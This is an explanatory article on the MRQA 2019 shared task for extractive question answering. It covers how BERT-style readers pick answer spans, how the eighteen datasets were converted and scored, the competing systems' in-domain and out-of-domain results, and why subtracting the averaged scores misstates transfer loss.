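# How well extractive question answering models generalise across datasets: the MRQA 2019 shared task and what followed

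## Extractive question answering: the task, the reader and the scores

Extractive question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system answers a question by selecting a continuous stretch of words, called a span, from a given text, called the context. A model that does this is called a reader. Interest in the task grew quickly after 2016, when researchers began to publish datasets large enough to train neural networks on it. By the end of 2018 the best readers scored higher than people on the best-known of these datasets, but the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition, named MRQA (Machine Reading for Question Answering), that was run to find out how well readers do on other kinds of questions. Ten teams trained systems on six datasets and competed on twelve different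 ones.

### One passage, three questions

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) gave the task its usual form. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a Wikipedia passage that describes precipitation as condensed water vapour that "falls under gravity". The accepted answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". To find it, a person has to read "under" as indicating a cause, not a place. A second question asks for a form of precipitation missing from a list ("graupel"), and a third asks where droplets collide with ice crystals ("within a cloud").

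The questions come without answer choices, so any span of the passage could be the answer. A passage of n words has n(n+1)/2 possible spans. SQuAD passages in the MRQA collection average 137 words, and a passage of that length has 9,453. Most are clearly wrong, and the hardest to rule out are right next to the correct one. Rajpurkar and colleagues built an early statistical model that found the right sentence for 79.3 per cent of questions, but the exact answer for only about 40 per cent.

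An extractive reader cannot answer yes or no, give a count, or combine words from different parts of the passage unless the answer happens to appear there as one continuous string. This restriction makes scoring easy and repeatable, because a script can compare the predicted string with an accepted one.

### How a BERT-style reader finds a span

Most systems in the competition built on BERT, a neural network from Google, or on one of its successors. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it in two stages. In pre-training, the network processed about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia with 15 per cent of the word pieces masked, and learned to predict the missing ones from the text on both sides. It also learned to predict whether one sentence follows another. In fine-tuning, it trained further on labelled examples of a particular task, here questions with marked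 answers. Using the text on both sides matters a great deal for this task. A version of BERT that used only the words on the left scored 77.8 F1 (explained below) on SQuAD's development data, against 87.9 for a comparable version that used both sides.

A reader of this type first splits the question and passage into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a vocabulary of about 30,000. It then joins them into one sequence: an opening marker, the question, a separator, the passage and a closing separator. The sequence passes through 12 layers in BERT-Base or 24 in the larger BERT-Large. In every layer, each token's representation takes in information from all the other tokens, so the question influences how the network represents each word of the passage. The output is one vector per token, written Tᵢ for the token at position i.

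Fine-tuning adds only two further vectors, S for the start of the answer and E for its end. The probability that the answer starts at token i is

start(i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S·Tₖ)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the passage. The end probability has the same form, with E in place of S. The reader then picks the pair (i, j) with the highest value of S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, on condition that j does not come before i. Training pushes up the probabilities of the correct start and the correct end.

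Fisch and colleagues supplied a slightly different baseline reader. It computes the start and end scores separately with small neural networks and combines them only when it chooses the pair with the largest product of probabilities, start(i) × end(j). Within a single passage, this gives the same answer as choosing the pair with the largest sum of scores, because multiplying the probabilities adds the scores in the exponent and the denominators are the same for every pair. If the reader gives "gravity" a start probability of 0.8 and an end probability of 0.9, and gives "under" a start probability of 0.15, the span "gravity" gets 0.72 and "under gravity" gets 0.135.

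BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, including the question and markers. The MRQA baseline therefore cuts a long passage into overlapping windows, each starting 128 tokens after the previous one, and puts the question at the start of each. With a 12-token question and three markers, each window has room for 497 passage tokens. A 900-token passage then yields five windows, which cover tokens 1–497, 129–625, 257–753, 385–881 and 513–900. Because the windows overlap, an answer that is cut off at the end of one appears in full in the next.

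The baseline scores each window separately and returns the span with the highest raw score across all windows. Probabilities would be a poor basis for this comparison because they sum to one within each window, so a wrong span can get a high probability even in a window without the answer. Raw scores don't fully solve this problem, because the baseline trains only on windows that contain the answer but must also score negative segments (windows without the answer) at test time.

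BERT can also return no answer. For SQuAD 2.0, a later version with unanswerable questions, Devlin and colleagues let the opening marker stand for "no answer". Their system returns a span only if the span's score exceeds the marker's by a margin tuned on development data. The MRQA baseline always returns a span.

### Exact match, F1 and the macro-average

The two standard scores both compare predicted and accepted answers after cleaning up the text. The official MRQA (2019) script follows SQuAD's rules, which convert the text to lower case, remove punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and reduce repeated spaces to one. Exact match (EM) is the share of questions for which the cleaned prediction is identical to an accepted answer.

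F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the accepted answer is "Santa Clara, California" and the reader returns "Santa Clara". Both predicted words occur in the accepted answer, so precision is 2/2 = 1. The prediction covers two of the three accepted words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 1 × (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

EM for the same question is 0. If a question has several accepted answers, the script keeps the score for the best match, then averages the scores over all questions. If a second annotator had marked only "Santa Clara", the same prediction would have earned full marks on both measures. Scoring is therefore more lenient on datasets with several accepted answers per question than on datasets with one.

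Answers that are simply wrong can also get partial credit. A reader that returns "19 October 1521" where the text has "19 October 1512" gets an F1 of 0.67. The MRQA script compares strings without checking their positions, so a reader is not penalised for picking the right word from an irrelevant sentence.

The literature uses the term "macro-average" in two ways. Rajpurkar and colleagues use it for the mean over questions within SQuAD. In MRQA it is the mean over datasets, each of which counts equally whatever its size. For example, if a model has an F1 of 60 on a dataset of 1,500 questions and 80 on a dataset of 219, its macro-average in the MRQA sense is 70, while pooling all the questions would give 62.5. MRQA's test sets do differ this much in size, and a small one can affect the ranking as much as a large one.

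### The six training datasets as first built

The form of a question depends a good deal on what its writer was looking at. For SQuAD, paid crowdworkers read a paragraph from one of 536 popular Wikipedia articles, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. The interface blocked copying and reminded workers to use their own words. Even so, annotators often borrowed part of the paragraph for the question, as Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues note in *Natural Questions*.

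The crowdworkers who wrote the questions for *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) also read the text first, but they saw two paragraphs and had to write questions that need both. Most pairs came from Wikipedia articles joined by a hyperlink. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". One paragraph identifies him as the singer Andrew Wood, and the other names his earlier band, Malfunkshun. In the original test, a system has to find the answer either among the two paragraphs for each question and eight irrelevant ones, or in the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues also reserved the development and test sets for questions that their own model could not answer confidently.

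For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) wanted questions that came from curiosity, so their question writers saw only the headline and summary points of a CNN article. A second group of workers received the full article and highlighted the answer or reported that there was none, and a third group settled disagreements. The workers agreed that about 9.5 per cent of the questions had no answer. In a manual comparison of 1,000 examples from each dataset, 33.9 per cent of NewsQA questions required inference or combining several sentences, compared with 20.5 per cent in SQuAD.

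*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) takes its questions and answers from 14 quiz websites and pairs them with web pages found through Bing and related Wikipedia articles, so the questions were written before the documents were chosen. Because nobody marked the answers in these documents, the dataset relies on distant supervision, which treats any occurrence of the answer string in a retrieved text as a correct span. This can easily label a span that the surrounding text does not support. For example, one question asks which 1961 film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and a page that describes *The Guns of Navarone* only as a 1961 war film contains the answer but no evidence for it. When a person checked a sample, the documents supported the answer for 79.7 per cent of the questions with Wikipedia evidence and 75.4 per cent of those with web evidence.

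SearchQA has much the same structure. Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) took clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, sent them to Google and kept the text snippets from the results, about 50 per question and 37 words each. They discarded questions whose answer did not appear in the snippets or was longer than three words. The resulting context is long and disjointed, and people struggle with it too. Student volunteers reached an F1 of only 57.6 on questions with a mix of one-word and longer answers.

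In 2019 Kwiatkowski and colleagues released Natural Questions, a dataset of queries of eight words or more that several users had typed into Google. An annotator received each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five results and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer within it, if the page contained them. Only 36 per cent of the examples have a short answer or a yes-or-no answer; for the rest, the annotator found a long answer alone or nothing suitable.

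| Dataset | Source of the questions | Had the writer seen the passage? | Source of the passages | Original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Yes | Wikipedia paragraphs | 107,785 |
| NewsQA | Crowdworkers | No, only headline and summary | CNN articles | 119,633 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz websites | No | Web pages and Wikipedia | 95,956 |
| SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* clues | No | Google snippets | 140,461 |
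| HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Yes, two paragraphs | Wikipedia | 112,779 |
| Natural Questions | Google users | No | Wikipedia pages | 307,373 (training set) |

Fisch and colleagues trimmed all six datasets to a common format for the competition, so scores on the MRQA versions are not directly comparable with scores on the originals.

### Human-level scores on familiar ground

Readers quickly reached the human score on SQuAD. Stanford University's leaderboard lists human performance on version 1.1 as 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1. In October 2018 an ensemble of BERT models, which pools their predictions, reached 87.4 EM and 93.2 F1, and a single BERT model reached an F1 of 91.8. Matching the human score on SQuAD 2.0 took a few months longer. In November 2018 a single BERT model scored an F1 of 83.1, against 89.5 for people. On 20 March 2019 an ensemble from a joint laboratory of the Harbin Institute of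 Technology and the company iFLYTEK passed the human score, with an EM of 87.1 against 86.8 and an F1 0.02 points higher.

The human score is easier to beat than it sounds. Rajpurkar and colleagues calculated it by treating one crowdworker's answer as a prediction and marking it against the others' answers. Most mismatches were over where the span began or ended, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", and few were real disagreements about the answer. A reader trained on tens of thousands of examples can learn where crowdworkers tend to begin and end an answer. It can then beat the human score by matching their choices more closely than they match one another's, without understanding the text better than a person does.

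The test questions also resembled the training questions. SQuAD's articles were divided at random into training, development and test portions, so no test article appears in the training data, but both sets of questions were collected about Wikipedia articles with the same procedure and instructions. Such a test is called in-domain, where "domain" means a dataset. Fisch and colleagues observed in 2019 that researchers still evaluated readers mainly in this way, although companies were already putting such systems into search engines and dialogue systems, where nobody controls what users ask. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had shown in 2017 that inserting a distracting sentence into a passage easily misled readers trained on SQuAD. Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MULTIQA*, could still point to only a handful of earlier studies of whether a reader trained on one dataset works on another.

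## Eighteen datasets in one format: how MRQA 2019 was built

Two of the six organisers of MRQA 2019, Alon Talmor and Robin Jia, had already studied how question answering models fail on unfamiliar material. Fisch and colleagues built the shared task from 18 existing datasets, without writing new questions. They cut and reshaped the datasets into one format and decided how much of each the competing teams could see.

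### Three splits

Split I consists of the six training datasets, with 516,819 training questions in total. Teams also received about 58,000 development questions from the same datasets, which they could use to check in-domain scores. These scores did not count towards the ranking.

Teams could not train on the six datasets in Split II. They received between 674 and 2,948 development questions from each, which they could use to compare versions of their systems, and the organisers kept back a separate set of test questions. The teams received no data from Split III and were not told the names of its datasets.

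MRQA (2019) first announced a smaller plan on its website, with ten test datasets, five of which would have development data. The development data would let teams measure their progress, and the hidden datasets would discourage them from tailoring systems to particular tests. Split II, which has development data, is therefore more lenient than Split III. A team that tries 20 versions of a system and keeps the one that scores best on the development questions of DROP, a Split II dataset, has used labelled DROP data, even if it never trained on it. Split III tests only domain generalisation, which uses no data from the target dataset, while Split II falls somewhere between that and domain adaptation, which uses some.

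| Split | Dataset | Source of questions | Source of contexts | Mean context length (tokens) | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | SQuAD | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 137 | 86,588 | 10,507 | – |
| I | NewsQA | Crowdworkers | News articles | 599 | 74,160 | 4,212 | – |
| I | TriviaQA | Quiz websites | Web snippets | 784 | 61,688 | 7,785 | – |
| I | SearchQA | *Jeopardy!* | Web snippets | 749 | 117,384 | 16,980 | – |
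| I | HotpotQA | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 232 | 72,928 | 5,904 | – |
| I | Natural Questions | Search logs | Wikipedia | 153 | 104,071 | 12,836 | – |
| II | BioASQ | Domain experts | Science articles | 248 | – | 1,504 | 1,518 |
| II | DROP | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 243 | – | 1,503 | 1,501 |
| II | DuoRC | Crowdworkers | Film plots | 681 | – | 1,501 | 1,503 |
| II | RACE | Domain experts | School examinations | 349 | – | 674 | 1,502 |
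| II | RelationExtraction | Templates | Wikipedia | 30 | – | 2,948 | 1,500 |
| II | TextbookQA | Domain experts | School textbooks | 657 | – | 1,503 | 1,508 |
| III | BioProcess | Domain experts | Biology textbook | 94 | – | – | 219 |
| III | ComplexWebQuestions | Crowdworkers | Web snippets | 583 | – | – | 1,500 |
| III | MCTest | Crowdworkers | Children's stories by crowdworkers | 244 | – | – | 1,501 |
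| III | QAMR | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 25 | – | – | 1,524 |
| III | QAST | Domain experts | Lecture transcripts | 298 | – | – | 220 |
| III | TREC | Crowdworkers | Wikipedia | 792 | – | – | 1,021 |

The organisers aimed for 1,500 test questions per held-out dataset and came close for nine datasets. They drew first on each dataset's original test questions, then on its original training and development questions if they needed more. They split each dataset by context, so no context appears in both its development and test portions.

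TREC, QAST and BioProcess fell short of the quota. QAST and BioProcess together have 439 of the 15,017 test questions (about 3 per cent) but make up a sixth of the macro-average. One BioProcess question counts almost seven times as much in the ranking as one DROP question. Scores on the small sets are also noisier. For a model with a true EM of 60, the standard error is about 3.3 points on 219 independent questions and about 1.3 points on 1,500.

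### The rules

The competition ran from May to August 2019. Every team had to use the Split I training data and no other question answering data. Teams could choose how to sample from the six datasets, in what order to present them and whether to leave examples out. They could also train on some other kinds of data. The official MRQA repository listed SNLI and MultiNLI, two collections of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence implies the other, and teams could propose more.

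The rules fixed the question answering data but not the pre-trained model. BERT's pre-training corpus includes English Wikipedia, which supplies the contexts of four of the twelve held-out datasets. A system that has not trained on the held-out questions may therefore still use a model that was pre-trained on some of the text they are about.

Teams submitted systems that ran as small servers on CodaLab, a platform for running other people's code. Each system received a context with its questions and returned a string for each question. The organisers ran the systems on the test questions and ranked them by F1, macro-averaged over the twelve test sets. They also reported EM, but it did not affect the ranking. The team with the highest score won 500 dollars.

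### The common format

The format requires the answer to appear as a span in the context and limits the context to 800 tokens. The software library spaCy splits the text into these tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. BERT splits many words further, so an 800-token context usually becomes more than 800 BERT tokens, and the baseline reader has to process it in several windows.

Some of the original datasets supply several documents or paragraphs for each question. The organisers joined these into one text, inserted markers before titles and at document and paragraph breaks, and cut everything after the 800th token. They kept a question only if its answer was in the part that remained. The limit reduces computation but favours questions whose answers come early in a long document.

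Many of the original datasets give the text of the answer but not its position in the context. For these, the organisers searched the context and marked every occurrence of the answer. In the repository's example, the answer is "42" and the context is "The answer is 42. 42 is the answer.", so both occurrences are marked. Both sentences support the answer here, but a string search can't check whether an occurrence does.

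Searching a passage for the answer's text can mark a place that doesn't support the answer. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) prints a passage from a Chinese school examination about how Sir Rowland Hill came to propose the first postage stamp. One item asks where the first stamp was made, and the correct option is "in England". Those words occur only once in the passage, in an opening sentence about the village where the story begins. A string search would mark them as the answer, although a pupil has to infer from the whole story that the stamp was English. This item would not have entered MRQA, because the organisers removed sentence-completion items, but the same problem can arise with any answer that comes without a position. The baseline reader trains on the first occurrence in each window, whether or not the surrounding words support the answer.

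Four of the held-out datasets, RACE, TextbookQA, BioProcess and MCTest, were originally multiple-choice tests. The organisers kept the correct option if it appeared in the context, discarded the wrong options, and removed questions that make no sense without them, such as those that begin "which of the following". Without the options, a question can have more than one right answer. Another question about the same passage asks who thought of using stamps, and the only correct option of the four is "Sir Rowland Hill". The passage also calls him "the gentleman", so a model that gave that answer would be right but score zero. The organisers checked random examples from these datasets by hand to reduce such cases.

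### What the conversion did to the training datasets

SQuAD changed least, because the organisers modelled the format on it. They dropped only the 1.1 per cent of examples whose answers were not in the first 800 tokens.

NewsQA became easier and smaller. Trischler and colleagues had included questions that the article might not answer, because they wanted systems to recognise when information is missing. The organisers removed the questions that the workers agreed had no answer, and another 4.5 per cent on which the workers never agreed. The length limit probably removed even more. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark report, gives NewsQA's original split sizes as 92,549, 5,166 and 5,126. These add up to 86 per cent of the full dataset, which is the share with an agreed answer. MRQA's training set has 74,160 questions, about a fifth fewer than the original 92,549.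 Most of the missing questions probably had answers that came after the 800th token.

For HotpotQA, the organisers kept the two paragraphs that the question writer had seen and left out the eight irrelevant ones. This makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to find the right paragraphs. Yang and colleagues found that a model scored an F1 of 63.6 with only the two relevant paragraphs and 58.3 with all ten. The organisers also removed yes-or-no questions, since "yes" is rarely a span of the text. These made up 6 of a sample of 100 questions, which explains only part of the reduction in the training data, from 90,564 questions in the original sets to 72,928 in MRQA's, or about 19%. Fisch and colleagues do not account for the rest.

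Natural Questions changed most in the conversion. In the original task, a system receives an entire Wikipedia page and must decide whether it answers the question. Kwiatkowski and colleagues regarded this decision as a core part of question answering, and in 51 per cent of their examples the annotator marked no answer. The organisers kept only examples with a short answer and replaced the page with the long answer the annotator had selected, usually a paragraph and sometimes a table, which shortened the context to 153 tokens on average. Because the annotator has already found the relevant passage, the system only has to pick a phrase from a text known to contain the answer.

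The length limit affects TriviaQA and SearchQA most. Their contexts average 784 and 749 tokens after cutting, so many must have reached the limit. A typical SearchQA context originally had about 1,850 words, of which the format keeps fewer than half. Cutting the text leaves fewer wrong candidate answers, but the conversion does not correct the unreliable labels that both datasets get from distant supervision.

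### What it did to the held-out datasets

Converting RACE to the shared format made its questions harder but narrowed their range. Lai and colleagues had built it as an alternative to datasets with span answers, which they thought a system could often solve by matching words. Teachers wrote four options for each question in their own words, so they could ask for the best summary of a passage or for its author's attitude. The conversion keeps only questions whose correct answer appears word for word in the passage, which rules out most questions of that kind. The reader also no longer has options to choose from, so a blind guess is no longer right one time in four. MRQA gives RACE as its example of a dataset that became harder. The organisers used only the more difficult high-school part, which has 69,394 questions, and included 2,176 of them. More may have qualified, since the organisers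 capped the test portion at about 1,500.

DROP tests reasoning about quantities, and many of its answers are numbers that a system has to calculate because they appear nowhere in the paragraph. Talmor and Berant found 33,573 extractive questions among its roughly 96,000, and only extractive questions could enter MRQA. A system may still have to compare two figures to choose the right name, but it never has to return a sum or a count, which makes MRQA's version easier than the original.

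In BioASQ, biomedical experts link each question to several research articles. The MRQA organisers made a separate example from each abstract that contains the exact answer, so the same question can appear with several contexts. The 1,518 test examples may therefore include far fewer distinct questions.

For DuoRC, one group of crowdworkers wrote questions from a Wikipedia summary of a film, and another group looked for the answers in a second summary of the film, taken from the film database IMDb. The organisers dropped questions that the second summary doesn't answer. RelationExtraction uses templates to turn database facts into questions. A record of where a person studied becomes "Where was x educated at?", with a single Wikipedia sentence of about 30 tokens as the context. The organisers kept only sentences that contain the answer. For TextbookQA, they left out true-or-false questions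 and questions with a diagram.

Two of the hidden datasets needed more preparation. QAST has questions about transcripts of hour-long lectures on speech and language processing, which far exceed the length limit, so the organisers manually selected a section around each answer. TREC has short factual questions from evaluations held between 1999 and 2002. A search program retrieved five Wikipedia articles for each question, and the organisers used the highest-ranked one with the answer in its first 800 tokens. In both datasets, the model receives a context that the organisers chose because it contains the answer.

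### What the format leaves out

The competition was in English only and excluded conversations with follow-up questions, searches of large collections and unanswerable questions. Fisch and colleagues gave practical reasons for restricting answers to spans. Scores for extracted answers are more stable than scores for free text, and many popular datasets were already extractive. Turning multiple-choice questions into extractive ones is also easier than the reverse, because plausible wrong options are difficult to write.

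The organisers tried to generate unanswerable questions automatically by distant supervision, pairing questions with texts that did not contain the answer string, but this produced too many errors. The shared task therefore left such questions out and does not test whether a system can recognise when it should decline to answer. Search engines and dialogue systems, which the organisers named among the industry applications of extractive question answering, often have to handle texts that do not contain the answer.

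The restrictions also make the datasets more alike. After conversion, every question in all 18 has a short answer that occurs word for word in a text of limited length. Models trained on Split I have already been trained on questions in this form, so the competition results probably understate how different the original datasets are.

### Is a dataset a domain?

In MRQA, test data could differ from training data in three ways. The passages could come from other sources, such as medical abstracts instead of Wikipedia. The questions could have different authors or styles, such as questions written by examiners or generated from templates. The relation between question and passage could also differ. For example, some question writers saw the passage and others did not, and some questions need information from several places in the text. Formally, the distribution of passages p(c), the distribution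 of questions p(q) and their joint distribution p(q, c) can each change, and the joint distribution can change even when the other two stay the same.

Comparing datasets does not separate these shifts. SQuAD and BioASQ differ in the source of the text, who wrote the questions, and whether the question or the text came first. They also differ in labelling, since people marked the answer spans in SQuAD and a string search found them in BioASQ. If a model does worse on BioASQ, the score alone is not enough to tell which difference was responsible. Part of the drop may come from different conventions for where an answer begins and ends, which have nothing to do with medicine.

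The descriptions of the datasets are also rough. Fisch and colleagues class NewsQA questions as independent of the passage, although the question writers had read the article's headline and summary points. They give the same label to Natural Questions, which uses Google queries from people who had seen none of the article. HotpotQA questions are supposed to require information from two paragraphs, but *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports that a BERT reader considering one paragraph at a time reached an F1 of 67.1 on the original ten-paragraph version, close to the best result then known.

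SQuAD and DROP are an even clearer case. Crowdworkers wrote the questions in both while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, and the questions are about 11 tokens long, so the two datasets are nearly the same on all three of MRQA's criteria. The important difference is that DROP's questions involve quantities. Talmor and Berant had allowed for this by including the linguistic phenomenon that a dataset is meant to test in their list of reasons for poor generalisation, along with the language of the text and the language of the question. In their experiments, DROP was far from every other dataset.

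Some datasets also closely resemble one another, and a single dataset can contain two domains. TriviaQA and SearchQA both pair quiz questions with web snippets, and models transferred between them more easily than between any other pair Talmor and Berant tried. TriviaQA comes in versions with web pages and with Wikipedia articles, which Talmor and Berant treated as separate datasets because the type of text made a difference.

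Treating each dataset as a domain avoids having to decide where one topic ends and another begins. This definition works fairly well for testing whether a model can handle material that other people collected for other purposes. But it is a poor guide to subject matter, and the twelve held-out datasets are not independent samples of what users might ask. A different twelve could change a model's macro-average, and perhaps the ranking of models.

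### What the ranking does not measure

MRQA's six training datasets are SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. A system that followed the standard procedure trained on all six, so its score on NewsQA's development questions, for example, is an in-domain score. The official ranking therefore does not measure transfer among these datasets. Testing whether a model trained only on SQuAD can answer NewsQA questions requires separate experiments that train on one dataset and test on another.

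Researchers still use the converted data, though often not in its original arrangement. *Self-Foveate (2025)*, a study of how to generate training questions from plain text, takes 2,500 contexts each from MRQA's versions of SQuAD and HotpotQA. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) train small models to imitate larger ones on all six Split I datasets except SearchQA, and use DROP, DuoRC and RelationExtraction as out-of-domain tests. They keep the 800-token limit but include only questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, which leaves 496 questions from DROP.

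"MRQA test set" can also mean different things. The copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, has a test portion of 9,633 questions. According to the *Dataset Card for MRQA 2019*, these come from the six datasets of Split II, and the numbers match the development questions that every team could see in 2019. The portion includes no official test questions and nothing from Split III. RelationExtraction supplies 2,948 of the 9,633 questions, so a plain average over them depends heavily on single-sentence contexts and template questions.

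## In-domain and out-of-domain scores in the shared task

Every system in the competition scored lower on the held-out datasets than on the ones it had trained on. BERT-Large, the better of the organisers' two baselines, reached a macro-averaged F1 of 76.3 on Split I, the six training datasets, and 61.8 on the twelve held-out datasets. The winning system, Baidu's D-Net, scored 84.1 and 72.5. It combined two pre-trained models newer than BERT, XLNet and ERNIE 2.0. Apple's Delphi, the runner-up, used XLNet alone.

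| System | Team | Split I | Split II | Split III | All twelve held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | Baidu | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi | Apple | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| FT_XLNet | Harbin Institute of Technology | 82.9 | 66.7 | 74.4 | 70.5 |
| HLTC | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | 81.0 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | Allen Institute for AI | 79.4 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
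| CLER | Fuji Xerox | 80.2 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 66.1 |
| Adv. Train | 42Maru and Samsung Research | 76.8 | 57.9 | 66.5 | 62.2 |
| BERT-Large | Organisers' baseline | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT-Multi-Finetune | Beijing Language and Culture University | 74.2 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 60.3 |
| BERT-Base | Organisers' baseline | 74.7 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 58.5 |
| HierAtt | Alexandria University | 71.1 | 50.5 | 61.7 | 56.1 |

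The Split I scores come from development questions that the teams already had, and the other scores come from hidden test questions. Fisch and colleagues list ten teams but give no scores for the team from the University of California, Irvine. The introduction to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Machine Reading for Question Answering* (2019) gives the number of entries as nine.

Ranking the systems by EM would have produced the same order. In *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*, the paper on Delphi, Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019) list EM scores of 60.4 for D-Net and 59.5 for Delphi. D-Net's lead is 0.9 points in EM and 1.8 in F1.

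The BERT-Large baseline has two published in-domain scores. The per-dataset results in the MRQA repository average 77.9 on Split I, and *D-NET* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses that figure to compare its system with the baseline. With that figure, the baseline's gap between Split I and the held-out datasets would be 16.1 points rather than 14.5. Neither the repository nor the organisers' paper explains the discrepancy, which may come from a second training run. The discrepancy matters because only 0.4 points separated BERT-Large from the system ranked just above it.

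### Scores on each dataset

Scores on individual datasets vary widely around the averages. In the table below, the baseline scores on Split I come from the repository. The Delphi scores on Split I are those that Longpre and colleagues report for an XLNet-Large model trained, like their submission, without paraphrased data. Dashes mark D-Net's missing scores on the individual training datasets, which neither the organisers' paper nor Baidu's includes.

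| Dataset | Split | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | Delphi | D-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | I | 86.7 | 88.4 | 94.5 | – |
| Natural Questions | I | 77.4 | 79.8 | 82.2 | – |
| HotpotQA | I | 76.6 | 79.0 | 82.6 | – |
| SearchQA | I | 76.7 | 79.0 | 82.8 | – |
| TriviaQA | I | 71.6 | 74.7 | 78.3 | – |
| NewsQA | I | 66.8 | 66.3 | 72.5 | – |
| RelationExtraction | II | 83.9 | 84.7 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
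| BioASQ | II | 60.8 | 66.6 | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| DuoRC | II | 53.3 | 55.1 | 63.4 | 66.6 |
| TextbookQA | II | 52.0 | 53.2 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| DROP | II | 37.9 | 43.5 | 58.9 | 61.5 |
| RACE | II | 39.5 | 41.4 | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| QAST | III | 77.0 | 80.8 | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| MCTest | III | 66.1 | 72.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| QAMR | III | 64.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| BioProcess | III | 57.4 | 63.6 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | III | 55.3 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 68.3 |
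| TREC | III | 54.0 | 53.6 | 65.8 | 66.8 |

D-Net had the highest F1 of the eleven systems on ten of the twelve held-out datasets. It narrowly lost on RACE and on QAST, which has only 220 questions. It had the highest EM on seven. Its largest gain over BERT-Large was 18 points on DROP, and its smallest was on RelationExtraction, where BERT-Large already did well.

### Why subtracting the averages is misleading

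The 14.5-point gap between BERT-Large's in-domain and out-of-domain averages may not be due only to unfamiliar data, because the two averages come from different questions and some datasets are much harder than others whatever a model trains on. BERT-Large scored 84.7 on RelationExtraction without training on it, but only 66.3 on NewsQA, which was in its training data.

Context length probably accounts for part of this. RelationExtraction contexts average 30 tokens, which gives 465 possible spans, while NewsQA contexts average 599 tokens, which gives 179,700. Other factors also matter, since QAMR's contexts are even shorter and BERT-Large scored only 67.4 there.

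NewsQA is also hard for a model trained only on it. In *Single-dataset Experts for Multi-dataset Question Answering*, Friedman, Dodge and Chen (2021) used RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, on the same datasets. Its F1 was 70.3 when trained and tested on NewsQA, and 90.9 when trained and tested on SQuAD. These in-domain scores differ by 20.6 points, which is more than BERT-Large's gap between Split I and the held-out datasets. They also tested UnifiedQA, whose training data included the original RACE. It scored 51.4 on MRQA's version of RACE and 82.0 on RelationExtraction, which it had not trained on.

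All eleven systems scored between 7.2 and 11.2 points higher on Split III than on Split II, even though the teams could not see Split III, which should have made it the harder test. Split III contains easier datasets, such as QAST and MCTest, so the higher scores are not evidence of better generalisation.

Split II's development questions may have helped teams a little. Longpre and colleagues kept the version of their model that scored best on a sample of them, and the top four systems scored between 0.8 and 1.6 points lower on Split II's test questions than on its development questions, while the BERT-Large baseline scored 0.3 points higher. But D-Net's proportional improvement over the baseline was similar on the two splits. It closed 27 per cent of the gap between BERT-Large's score and a perfect score on Split II, and 29 per cent on Split III.

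Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* with a hypothetical model that is trained on dataset A and scores 90 on A but 75 on datasets B and C. If the same model would score 80 on B after training on B, 10 of the 15 points it lost there reflect the difficulty of B, and only 5 come from training on a different dataset. A model trained on C scores only 70 on C, so training on A did no harm in that case, even though the score fell by 15 points.

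The calculation needs the self-trained score, which is what the same model scores on a dataset after training on it:

source drop = self-trained score on A − score on B after training on A

target drop = self-trained score on B − score on B after training on A

source drop = target drop + (self-trained score on A − self-trained score on B)

The last term measures how much harder B is than A and has nothing to do with transfer. If every dataset in a study serves as both a training set and a test set, this term averages out to zero, and the mean source drop equals the mean target drop. In MRQA the training datasets and the ranked datasets are different, so the term doesn't cancel. The 14.5 points therefore combine transfer loss and differences in difficulty in unknown proportions.

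Calderon and colleagues measured source and target drops in more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven language tasks. For question answering, they divided SQuAD 2.0 into six Wikipedia topics, such as history and technology, and trained and tested models on every combination. A large RoBERTa model averaged 82.0 on its training topic and 81.7 on the others. Its worst source drop was 6.0 points, and its worst target drop was 2.5. Across the fine-tuned models, differences in difficulty accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in source drops and 14 per cent of the variation in target drops. The drops are bound to be smaller than in MRQA because the topics all come from one dataset with one set of annotation rules. The study supports the method of measurement, but its figures don't estimate MRQA's transfer loss.

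### Training the baseline on the target datasets

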